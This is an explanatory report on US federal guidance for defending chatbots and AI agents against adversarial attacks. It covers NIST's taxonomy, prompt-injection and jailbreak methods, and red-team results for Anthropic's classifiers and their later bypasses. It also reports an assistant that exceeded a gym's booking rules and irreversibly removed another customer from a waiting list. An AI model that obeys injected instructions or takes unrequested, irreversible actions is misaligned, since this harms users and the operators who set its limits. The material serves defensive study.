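# US government guidance on protecting conversational AI systems from adversarial attacks

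## Conversational AI systems and the agencies that write guidance for them

A conversational AI system is a chatbot or assistant built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and replies by predicting what should follow its input. Companies and public bodies use these systems to answer customers, search internal documents and, increasingly, do small tasks such as booking an appointment or issuing a refund. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave, leak information or stop working. In the United States, official guidance on resisting these attacks comes mainly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). It consists of a taxonomy of attacks, sets of security controls (specific safeguards, such as access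 restriction or logging, that an organisation can implement and audit), deployment advice and test results. Most of it is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft.

### How an assistant handles a message

A customer might tell an online shop's assistant that a lamp arrived broken and ask for a refund. The shop has already written a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and goes before the user's messages. It might require the model to be polite, discuss only orders and deliveries, and pass any refund above $100 to a member of staff. The shop's software places the complaint after the system prompt, then searches company documents for passages about damaged goods and adds the best matches. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets the model answer from the shop's current returns policy without having to rely on what it learned in training.

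The system prompt, the complaint and the retrieved passages are now all in the context window, which is all the text the model can read at once when it writes a reply. The model processes that text as tokens, which are fragments about the size of a short word. It predicts the next token, appends it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete.

For a refund, the model also needs the order record, so it writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and the order number to look up. Ordinary software outside the model reads the request, queries the order database and adds the record to the context window. The model may then write a second request, for a refund of $40. An LLM connected to tools in this way is an agent. Because the model only writes text and never touches the database or payment system itself, the point where other software carries out or rejects its requests is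 a natural place for a conventional permissions check. An output filter may scan the finished reply before the customer sees it, looking for things the shop does not want to send, such as another customer's address. The filter is one kind of guardrail, which is any rule, filter or classifier meant to block forbidden inputs, outputs or actions.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA and NSA wrote with Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, lists an agent's parts as the LLM, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. It notes that each added part gives an attacker another way in. In one customer-support scenario, the attack exploits poorly controlled permissions rather than clever wording. An organisation lets an agent sort support tickets and fetch account information. It adds another company's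 scheduling component without reviewing that component's privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker then takes over the component. Because the agent relies on old permission decisions instead of checking each request, the attacker reaches the account-management functions, and from there the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

Any badly configured business software could fail like that, so the agencies want organisations to treat AI security as part of ordinary cyber security. But one weakness comes from the language model itself.

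### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives the shop's $100 rule, the customer's complaint and the returns policy as a single sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the operator's part more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that no mechanism inside the model enforces. If a retrieved page contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it. An attack that hides instructions in content the model reads on a user's behalf is called an indirect prompt injection.

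Databases had a similar problem, and programmers found a reliable fix. A website might build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed in the "name" box. A visitor who typed a piece of SQL, the standard database language, could then change what the command did. This is called SQL injection, and the security company Malwarebytes traces the first documented exploit to the researcher Jeff Forristal in 1998. To prevent it, the programmer writes the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command first and then uses the text only as a value for the blank, so it does not execute anything the text contains. SQL injection still occurs because some programmers still paste visitors' text into commands, but those who keep the two separate can rule it out.

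An LLM has no such blank for data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a frequent co-author of the American guidance, explains the difference in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. Researchers are trying to detect injection attempts, train models to prioritize instructions over text in the data that looks like instructions, and mark for the model which text is data. The NCSC regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an NCSC official as saying that "there is only ever 'next token'" inside the model. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that he argues current mitigations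 are doomed to failure, but this is stronger than the words it quotes, which concern complete mitigation. A filter that stops most attempts is still worth having, but it gives far less assurance than a database that cannot run a name as a command.

The NCSC would rather designers think of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority can manipulate into using its authority for them. On this view, the shop should assume that someone will eventually manipulate its assistant, and should consider what the assistant could do then. If the refund tool rejects any sum above $100, a manipulated model can lose the shop at most $100 per request. If the limit is only in the system prompt, it stops working as soon as the model fails to follow it.

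### Attack, error and uninstructed action

Assistants also do harm without an attacker. A model may make an ordinary error, such as misreading a shop's returns policy and promising 60 days instead of 30. An agent may also take a step that nobody asked for. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses a case, reported by ABC News on 10 August 2026, in which an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user had wanted a class but had not explicitly approved the method. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is about uninstructed actions, and it counts anything an agent does because of an adversary's prompt injection as instructed.

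Whether a request is an attack depends on the person's intent, and its wording can look harmless. In another scenario from the joint guidance on agents, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access across the file system, so it installs the patch and deletes the logs, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. A deleted log looks the same whether an attacker wanted it gone, the model misread a request or the agent took an unintended shortcut, so investigators have to trace the instruction to its source. Narrow permissions help in all of these cases, but a filter for hostile prompts would not have helped the customer on the gym's waiting list.

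### Who the agencies are

NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, is the federal government's measurement and standards body. It does research, builds tests and writes guidelines. Its page, *Super intelligence*, presents both the guidelines and the international standards NIST supports as voluntary.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) works with companies and universities to build example security solutions from products already on the market. According to NCCoE's *Mission & Vision*, it publishes the reference design, component list, configuration files and code so that other organisations can reproduce each solution. Another NIST centre tests advanced AI. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn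 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes CAISSI as industry's main government contact for testing. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities relevant to cyber attacks or biological and chemical weapons, examines foreign models for hidden behaviour, and works on security guidelines with the rest of NIST.

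CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, has a more operational job, helping to defend the networks of civilian federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure such as power and water. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert sent out on 1 December, reported that the agency had responded to numerous incidents in which intruders used LLM-driven agents to work faster and at larger scale. The alert is about attacks carried out with AI, which are easy to confuse with attacks on AI. For example, Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) states the subject correctly in its headline but then introduces the same document as a guide to AI-powered cyberattacks.

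NSA is an intelligence agency that also protects national security systems, which are military and intelligence networks and others that handle classified information. Its centre for AI security serves those systems and the companies that supply the military. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing." For the shop's assistant, that would cover learning from tampered training data, giving a refund to a fraudster and revealing a customer's address.

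### Guidelines, drafts and binding rules

An organisation may follow a voluntary guideline in full, in part or not at all. For example, NIST is planning control overlays, which are sets of controls chosen from its general catalogue, each adapted to one kind of system. NIST tells organisations that they need not use the overlays and may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them.

Agencies publish drafts of their guidance so that anyone can criticise them during a comment period. NIST often publishes a concept paper or an annotated outline first, then an initial public draft, and later a final version. In January 2024 it published a taxonomy of attacks on AI, with voluntary guidelines on identifying and mitigating them, and it finalised a revised edition in March 2025. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on agents, with comments open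 until 18 December. As of early December 2026, the March 2025 edition is the latest final version, and the wording of the new draft may still change.

CISA has the legal power to issue binding operational directives to civilian federal agencies, such as Binding Operational Directive 26-04, on which security updates to install first. In its December alert, CISA also recommended that directive to organisations in general as a framework for setting priorities, but it is only advice for those outside the federal government, such as private banks. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a voluntary document still in draft, adds AI-specific priorities to NIST's general cybersecurity framework. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that the profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs.

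### AI becomes SI

Readers of these documents will see two names for the same technology. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), President Donald Trump's executive order of 29 September, directs all executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The instruction covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

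Trump's order gives "super intelligence" (SI) the meaning that the US Code already gives AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. Technology companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine that surpasses human abilities, but in a federal document SI can mean an ordinary chatbot, such as one that answers questions about parking permits. Stanciuc notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) that the order does not change older rules, contracts and grants, and that it gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress to consider.

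NIST renamed its overlay project on 20 October, from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), and left its earlier publications unaltered. NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. Giella found both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence" on State Department and Energy Department pages, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Anyone searching for federal guidance has to try both terms.

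### The main documents

The oldest document still in regular use is a set of guidelines for secure AI development that CISA (2023) and the NCSC published in November 2023, mainly for providers of AI systems. Joint advice followed in April 2024 for organisations that run AI designed and developed by someone else (Australian Signals Directorate, 2024). The May 2025 data security sheet appears in the news list on NSA's *Artificial Intelligence* page. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on agents on 1 May 2026.

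| Document | Date | Issuer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for Secure AI System Development | November 2023 | CISA, UK NCSC | Finished, voluntary |
| Deploying AI Systems Securely | April 2024 | NSA, CISA, Australian Signals Directorate and others | Finished, voluntary |
| Adversarial Machine Learning (AI 100-2e2025) | March 2025 | NIST | Finished, voluntary |
| AI Data Security | May 2025 | NSA, CISA and others | Finished, voluntary |
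| Cyber AI Profile | December 2025 | NIST | Preliminary draft; comments closed 30 January 2026 |
| Control overlays for AI systems | Concept paper August 2025, first outline January 2026 | NIST | In development |
| Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services | May 2026 | Australian Signals Directorate, CISA, NSA and others | Finished, voluntary |
| Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response | October 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA | Version 1.0, voluntary |
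| Adversarial Machine Learning (SP 2400-102e2026) | November 2026 | NIST | Public draft; comments until 18 December 2026 |

As of early December 2026, none of these agencies appears to have issued a finished guideline solely for conversational AI. Their finished documents cover AI systems in general, the data those systems rely on, or AI agents. NIST has also described how it secured one of its own chatbots, but that account covers only that system.

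The closest guidance in preparation is an overlay for assistants built on LLMs, one of five use cases on the page for NIST's project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST planned to release a public draft for its first use case early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, followed by the others one at a time. It started with predictive AI, such as systems that screen job applications or credit requests, and released an annotated outline for that use case in January 2026. The project page listed no draft for assistants when NIST last updated it on 20 October 2026, nor did NIST's list of AI news in early December.

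## How NIST classifies attacks on language models

In slides on its control overlay for predictive AI, NIST (2026) lists three steps: define the use case, identify the attacks that apply and the known mitigations, then choose and adapt controls. The attacks and mitigations come from NIST's taxonomy, whose latest final edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. The taxonomy sorts these attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

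A hypothetical attack on a bank illustrates NIST's classification. The bank's app includes an assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts and can read their payments. A fraudster sends a customer one cent. In the reference field, where most people write "rent" or "dinner", he puts text that reads like an instruction to the assistant. The next day, the customer asks about her recent payments. The assistant reads the fraudster's text along with the rest of the list, tells her that her account is at risk, and gives her a phone number that the fraudster answers.

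### The type of system and the stage of the attack

Predictive AI sorts or scores its inputs, as when a bank's model flags suspicious card payments. Generative AI produces new content such as text or images, so the bank's assistant belongs to this half of the taxonomy. Some attacks work on both types, such as poisoning, which means tampering with training data, a model or a document store to change later behaviour. Others work on only one type, such as evasion, which means changing an input so that a predictive model misclassifies it. A thief uses evasion when he varies the details of a card payment until the fraud detector lets it through.

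The taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding computers and software to older cybersecurity taxonomies, and they exclude failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. If the fraudster stole an employee's password and edited the bank's records, the taxonomy would not cover it. It also would not cover the Australian gym booking, because nobody attacked that assistant. A bank that used only this taxonomy would therefore miss many of its risks.

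The life cycle has two main stages, training and deployment. An LLM is usually pre-trained on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. It is then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. Deployment begins when people use the finished model. The one-cent payment is a deployment-stage attack because the fraudster changes only the finished model's input.

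The stage of an attack affects who can prevent it. With generative AI, one company often collects the data and trains the model while another builds the product. If someone poisoned the model before the bank bought access to it, the bank's product will have the same flaw, and the bank may be unable to detect it. The payment reference, by contrast, reaches the model through software that the bank controls. Vassilev and colleagues link many deployment-stage attacks to four common practices: putting the operator's instructions in a system prompt, passing the model's output straight to other software, building agents, and fetching outside material while the system runs, which is the practice that exposed the bank's assistant.

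### What the attacker wants

For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues define four attacker goals. One is availability breakdown, in which the attacker tries to deny other people or programs timely and consistent access to the system. A payment reference containing an instruction to do a long, pointless task before every answer would do this on a small scale.

An integrity violation makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce output that serves the attacker. The fraudster wants this because he needs the customer to believe the false warning, and she is more likely to believe it from her bank's app than from a stranger's text message.

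In a privacy compromise, the attacker gains unauthorised access to restricted or proprietary information, such as the customer's balance, a document in the assistant's store, part of the training data, or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Security specialists would normally call much of this confidentiality, but researchers in adversarial machine learning tend to use "privacy" for all of it. In NIST's terms, the theft of a company's model is therefore a privacy compromise even if it exposes nobody's personal data.

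The last goal, misuse enablement, applies only to generative AI. The attacker gets around technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use. A customer might persuade the bank's assistant to write a convincing phishing email. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce something its operator's policy forbids. NIST does not divide misuse by subject, such as weapons or fraud, because the same techniques often defeat the restrictions regardless of what content is forbidden.

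An attack can have more than one goal. If the fraudster's text also made the assistant send him the customer's balance, he would be attacking both integrity and privacy. A bank that recorded only the false warning would miss the leak.

### What the attacker can do and knows

An attacker's capabilities are the parts of the system he can reach. The taxonomy has four for generative AI:

- Training data control: he can add or change some of the material from which the model learns.
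- Query access: he can send messages to the model and read its replies.
- Resource control: he can change documents, web pages or other material that the model will read while in use.
- Model control: he can change the model itself, either through a public fine-tuning service or because its developer has released the weights.

The fraudster uses resource control. Anyone who can send a payment can write in the reference field, and the customer then asks the assistant the question. In NIST's taxonomy, the attacker in a direct prompting attack is the system's main user, while the attacker in an indirect prompt injection is a third party and the main user is often the victim. Banning accounts that repeatedly send hostile messages may deter direct attackers, but in the one-cent fraud the messages to the assistant come from the customer's account.

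An attacker's knowledge of the system can range from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user can see. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might know a model's architecture but not its weights. The fraudster needs only black-box knowledge, because he can open his own account, send himself payments and watch how the assistant responds.

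Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the normal interface. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system would perform in the worst case. White-box attacks include adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence they must defeat. The categories can overlap in practice. An attacker may develop an input on a model whose weights are public and then try it on a closed commercial model. These inputs sometimes work on both models, so keeping a model's details secret gives limited protection.

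### The numbered identifiers

In NIST's terms, the fraud would be a deployment-stage, black-box attack on the integrity of a generative system, carried out through resource control. It is a case of indirect prompt injection, which the 2025 edition numbers NISTAML.015.

The first two digits after the point refer to a heading in the index: 01 for availability, 02 for integrity, 03 for privacy, 04 for misuse and 05 for the supply chain, meaning models and other components that a developer gets from someone else. A third digit identifies the specific attack. An attack keeps its number wherever it appears, so prompt injection is NISTAML.018 under both misuse and availability. Someone who sees only the number cannot tell what the attacker wanted, so the bank would have to record NISTAML.02, for integrity, alongside NISTAML.015.

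| Identifier | Attack on generative AI | Headings in the index | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISTAML.013 | Data poisoning | Availability, integrity | Adds or alters training data |
| NISTAML.015 | Indirect prompt injection | Availability, integrity, privacy | Hides instructions in material the model reads |
| NISTAML.018 | Prompt injection | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse | Writes hostile input as the main user |
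| NISTAML.023 | Backdoor poisoning | Integrity, privacy | Plants a trigger that changes the model's behaviour |
| NISTAML.024 | Targeted poisoning | Integrity | Changes the replies to particular queries |
| NISTAML.027 | Misaligned outputs | Integrity | Makes the system produce content that suits the attacker |
| NISTAML.033 | Membership inference | Privacy | Works out whether a record was in the training data |
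| NISTAML.035 | Prompt extraction | Privacy | Obtains the system prompt |
| NISTAML.036 | Leaking information from user interactions | Privacy | Makes the model coax information out of a user and pass it on |
| NISTAML.037 | Training data attacks | Privacy | Attacks during pre-training or fine-tuning |
| NISTAML.038 | Data extraction | Privacy | Draws private text out of the training data or context window |
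| NISTAML.039 | Compromising connected resources | Privacy | Makes the system leak from a mailbox or other source it can open |
| NISTAML.051 | Model poisoning | Supply chain | Supplies a model with a hidden flaw |

Some entries in the scheme are methods and others are results, so the fraud could count as NISTAML.015 for the hidden instruction or as NISTAML.027 for the false warning. Jailbreaks have no number of their own and come under NISTAML.018, which is called "prompt injection" in the index but "direct prompting attacks" in the chapter that explains it. NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, for two kinds of availability attack, appear in the text but are missing from the index. Fine-tuning a model so that it stops refusing requests is discussed in the text but has no number. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has also listed an error on the first page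 of the index, which NIST intends to correct in a later revision. Two banks could log the same incident under different numbers and both be following NIST, so organisations would have to agree on a rule for choosing the number before adding up their incidents.

### From the 2019 draft to the agent edition

NIST's taxonomy is older than today's chatbots. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, from NIST and the research organisation MITRE, drew on more than a dozen academic surveys for *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), a draft report (NISTIR 8269). They divided the subject into attacks, defences and consequences. They separated consequences from the attacker's intentions because the outcome also depends on the defences and may not be what the attacker wanted. Their outline of attacks included poisoning and evasion but had no entry for prompts.

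April Galyardt, Nathan VanHoudnos and a colleague at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute criticised the draft in *Comments on NIST IR 8269*. They wrote that it summarised academic literature and focused on classification and supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. They urged NIST to take a broader view because the taxonomy would be important in shaping policy and research. The draft's outline named unsupervised and reinforcement learning as possible targets, so the complaint was about emphasis.

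NIST does not appear to have published a reply. According to its page for the draft by Tabassi and colleagues, it had moved the deadline for comments from December 2019 to the end of January 2020, and NCCoE was still reviewing the comments in December 2020. NIST never finalised the draft and withdrew it in March 2023, replacing it with Oprea and Vassilev's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), which was open for comment until 30 September.

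The final version of that replacement, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), came out in January 2024 but kept 2023 in its number, AI 100-2e2023. It classified attacks by learning method, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and no longer treated consequences as a separate dimension. Its keywords now included generative models, large language models and chatbots.

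The March 2025 edition, AI 100-2e2025, added the numbered index and restructured the section on generative AI. NIST says it covers all viable learning methods, including unsupervised, federated and reinforcement learning, across several kinds of data. This answers the part of the Carnegie Mellon criticism about supervised learning, but the other part still has some force. AI 100-2e2025 draws on expert consultation and original research, but it describes its taxonomy as one of the "most widely studied and currently effective attacks", and an attack has to attract researchers before it can be widely studied. It also doesn't try to cover the whole literature, which amounts to more than 11,354 papers since 2021 by NIST's count.

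The 2025 edition has only two paragraphs on agents. According to them, agents are open to many of the same attacks as other generative systems, with worse results because agents can run code or send data out. They also describe research on agent security as being at an early stage. NIST cited this edition in January 2026, when it asked the public about agent security in the Federal Register (2026). In webinar slides that April, NIST (2026) said it planned to extend its existing taxonomies and other guidance to cover agents.

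NIST said in 2025 that it planned to update the taxonomy every year, and it released this draft almost twenty months later, on 9 November 2026. Hamin (2026) and four co-authors, including Vassilev and Oprea, keep the title *Adversarial Machine Learning* and the same main dimensions, but the draft has a new number, SP 2400-102e2026. According to NIST, it has a general index and a separate one for attacks on agents.

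Until NIST finalizes the text, a bank that starts logging attacks by NIST identifier should use the March 2025 ones and record the edition. This matters most if the bank's assistant can transfer money as well as read financial information, because the new index is for such systems.

### From a named attack to a chosen defence

A common vocabulary is most useful when two organisations need to discuss the same attack. If the bank asks its supplier whether the model resists prompt injection, the supplier might answer with tests in which users tried to talk the model into breaking its own rules. Those tests would reveal little about hostile text in payment references. If the bank instead asks about NISTAML.015 and specifies resource control, the supplier knows to plant hostile text in material that the model reads for someone else. Vassilev and colleagues wrote the taxonomy partly because machine-learning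 and cybersecurity specialists used different terms for the same things.

The bank still has to decide which defenses to install. For indirect prompt injection, the 2025 edition describes training a model to trust some instructions more than others, detecting injected text, filtering instructions out of outside material, and marking that material as untrusted. Like the NCSC, it suggests designing systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed, for instance by using several models with different permissions. It does not rank these measures or distinguish what a bank needs for an assistant that only reads payments from what it needs for one that makes them.

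Vassilev and colleagues write that the taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should make decisions about AI in light of the attacks and the limits of the defences. They also don't recommend an acceptable level of risk, because it depends on the use. This is reasonable for a reference work, since a false answer about opening hours does a bank much less harm than a false fraud warning.

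A ranking would also be hard to justify on the available evidence, because researchers test defences under different assumptions and with different methods, and their results are often impossible to compare. The NIST report says that anyone who proposes a defence should also try to break it, but this is slow and difficult, and new defences often look very strong until someone tries an attack that their inventors did not foresee.

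NIST's overlays are meant to match the named attacks to specific controls. Until there is one for assistants, the bank has to do the matching itself, starting by deciding whether its assistant needs to read payment references at all.

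## Jailbreaks and the safeguards against them

A bank customer who wants a phishing email can ask the bank's assistant to write one. The model will probably refuse, because its developer trained it to decline such requests. An input that gets it to write the email anyway is a jailbreak. Unlike the fraudster with the one-cent payment, the customer doesn't need a victim to prompt the assistant, and he can keep trying until the bank stops him.

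### Why a model that refuses can be talked round

An LLM learns to continue text, to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. These objectives are usually compatible, but an attacker can make them conflict, for example by giving the model a character to play who would never refuse. The model must then break character to refuse, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will do so.

A model's training to refuse also generalises less widely than its abilities. The model picks up many languages, codes and file formats from a very large body of text, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, mostly in ordinary prose. It may therefore answer a request written in an unusual form when it would refuse the same request in plain English. The developer can add that form to the training examples, but an attacker can then look for another. Vassilev and colleagues classify the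 jailbreaks that people write by hand by these two weaknesses, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

### The main families

Role-play and false claims of authority give the model a reason to comply. The customer might say that he is writing a crime novel or that he runs the bank's staff training. The model can't check either claim, and both are sometimes true. Banks do send their own staff mock phishing emails, for example.

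An attacker can also escalate gradually. For example, he might ask how banks word their security notices, then ask for a sample, then ask for a more urgent version. Each request is only a small step from text already in the context window. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at the network company Cisco got past the safety filters of major chatbots within five turns. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, reached 88%.

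Attackers can disguise a request with a cipher, a rare language or a riddle, or scatter pieces of it through a longer text. The disguise can make the model's answer worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the question and disguised the answer. The paper raises the gap between those two scores as a concern, because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

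Automatically optimised text needs no cover story. A program searches for a string *s* which, added to a forbidden request *x*, makes the model likely to open its reply with words of agreement:

$$s^{*}=\arg\max_{s}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p\,(y_i \mid x, s, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Here *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the desired opening, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token, given all the text before it. The formula scores only the opening. The attacker relies on the model to continue in the same way, because a model that predicts the next token tends to stay consistent with the text so far.

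### The defences a message meets

The first safeguard is an input classifier, usually a smaller model that reads the prompt and estimates how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category. The software blocks the request if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users. The classifier also adds computing to every message, though nearly all messages are harmless. It fails when the harm is not visible in the prompt. In what Cunningham and colleagues call a reconstruction attack, the prompt contains only innocent-looking fragments, which the chatbot assembles into the forbidden question.

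Refusal training takes effect next, inside the main model. It adds almost no computing because refusing is part of generating the reply. Wrong refusals are harder to adjust here because there is no separate threshold to change. They can also hinder people defending a network. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, reports that after a breach in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that its main cloud LLM would not analyse the forensic data, which delayed its response. Refusal training can fail when the model's objectives conflict or a request is phrased unusually, and it does not stop an attacker who switches to a model without it.

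An output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Because it judges the reply rather than the request, it can catch attacks whose wording nobody foresaw. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the approach that Cunningham and colleagues later revised, output classifiers mitigate many common jailbreaks, including optimised text. The original system, with one classifier on the input and another on the output, required about 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic. An output classifier fails when the attacker gets the model to answer in code words or metaphors that make sense only when read with the question.

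Account monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, usually after they have taken place. It can connect requests that look harmless individually, such as requests for 30 fragments of one piece of malware. It doesn't interrupt honest customers with refusals, though it occasionally leads to one being suspended, and it requires storage and analysts' time. But the attacker may already have what he wanted by the time the pattern is found, and he can make it harder to find by spreading the work over several accounts.

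### Constitutional classifiers under test

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its filters constitutional classifiers because it trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written constitution, a set of rules about forbidden and permitted content. The 2026 version that Cunningham and colleagues describe covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It replaces separate input and output classifiers with exchange classifiers, which evaluate each part of a reply together with the prompt that produced it. Harmful content disguised as a riddle is much easier to recognise when the classifier also processes the instruction to write in riddles.

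To save computing, the system works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the guarded model has already computed while processing each token:

$$p_t=\sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t+b)$$

The vector *ψ*ₜ holds those internal numbers at token *t*. Training determines *W* and *b*, and *σ* turns the result into a probability of harm. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not block a reply. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need roughly 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

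When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic. In the final score, the probe has a weight of 0.55 and the classifier has a weight of 0.45.

Anthropic tested four designs by red teaming, which means making authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. Participants had eight target questions about weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a forbidden subject. Other LLMs graded the answers against a list of criteria. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unguarded model's answer did, and a strategy that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

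| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing, relative to first design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

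Four strategies got the model protected by separate classifiers to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. No strategy did so against the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. The final design's one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

The saving in computing is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain because the testers found so few high-risk vulnerabilities. In 198,000 attempts, they would have found between three and four at the first design's rate, and one or two at the rate of the two middle designs. Finding only one is encouraging, but luck could explain much of the difference. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties between some of the tests.

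The improvement in wrong refusals depends on which system the final design is compared with. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of the system published in 2025. Their rebuilt version of that system refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. These figures count all blocked traffic, so they include some justified refusals.

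Later attacks were more successful. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier sequence, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues announced, in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, what they believe is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers. By May, according to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), the attack had got 92–100% of its queries past the deployed biology classifier on three Claude models, in a test with 25 harmful prompts. One of the three was Sonnet 4.5, the model that the final design guards. The attack reduced the models' performance by less than 5%, so the attacker no longer had to accept a much worse answer.

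The classifiers therefore only delay determined specialists and make their attacks more difficult. They work much better against people who reuse old jailbreaks. On a fixed set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges, only about 1.4% of attacks got past a probe used alone, but recorded attacks can't adapt to the defence.

### Wider margins for stronger models

Anthropic accepted far more wrong refusals to improve security when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin, and sent blocked requests to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards on average.

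SC Media reports that these safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when the tests made no attempt to evade them. Anthropic then ran automated attacks of up to 400 turns, in which the attacker could go back and try another path after each block. These attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Because Opus 4.8 is a different model, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the classifiers. Anthropic also described most of the tasks as simple.

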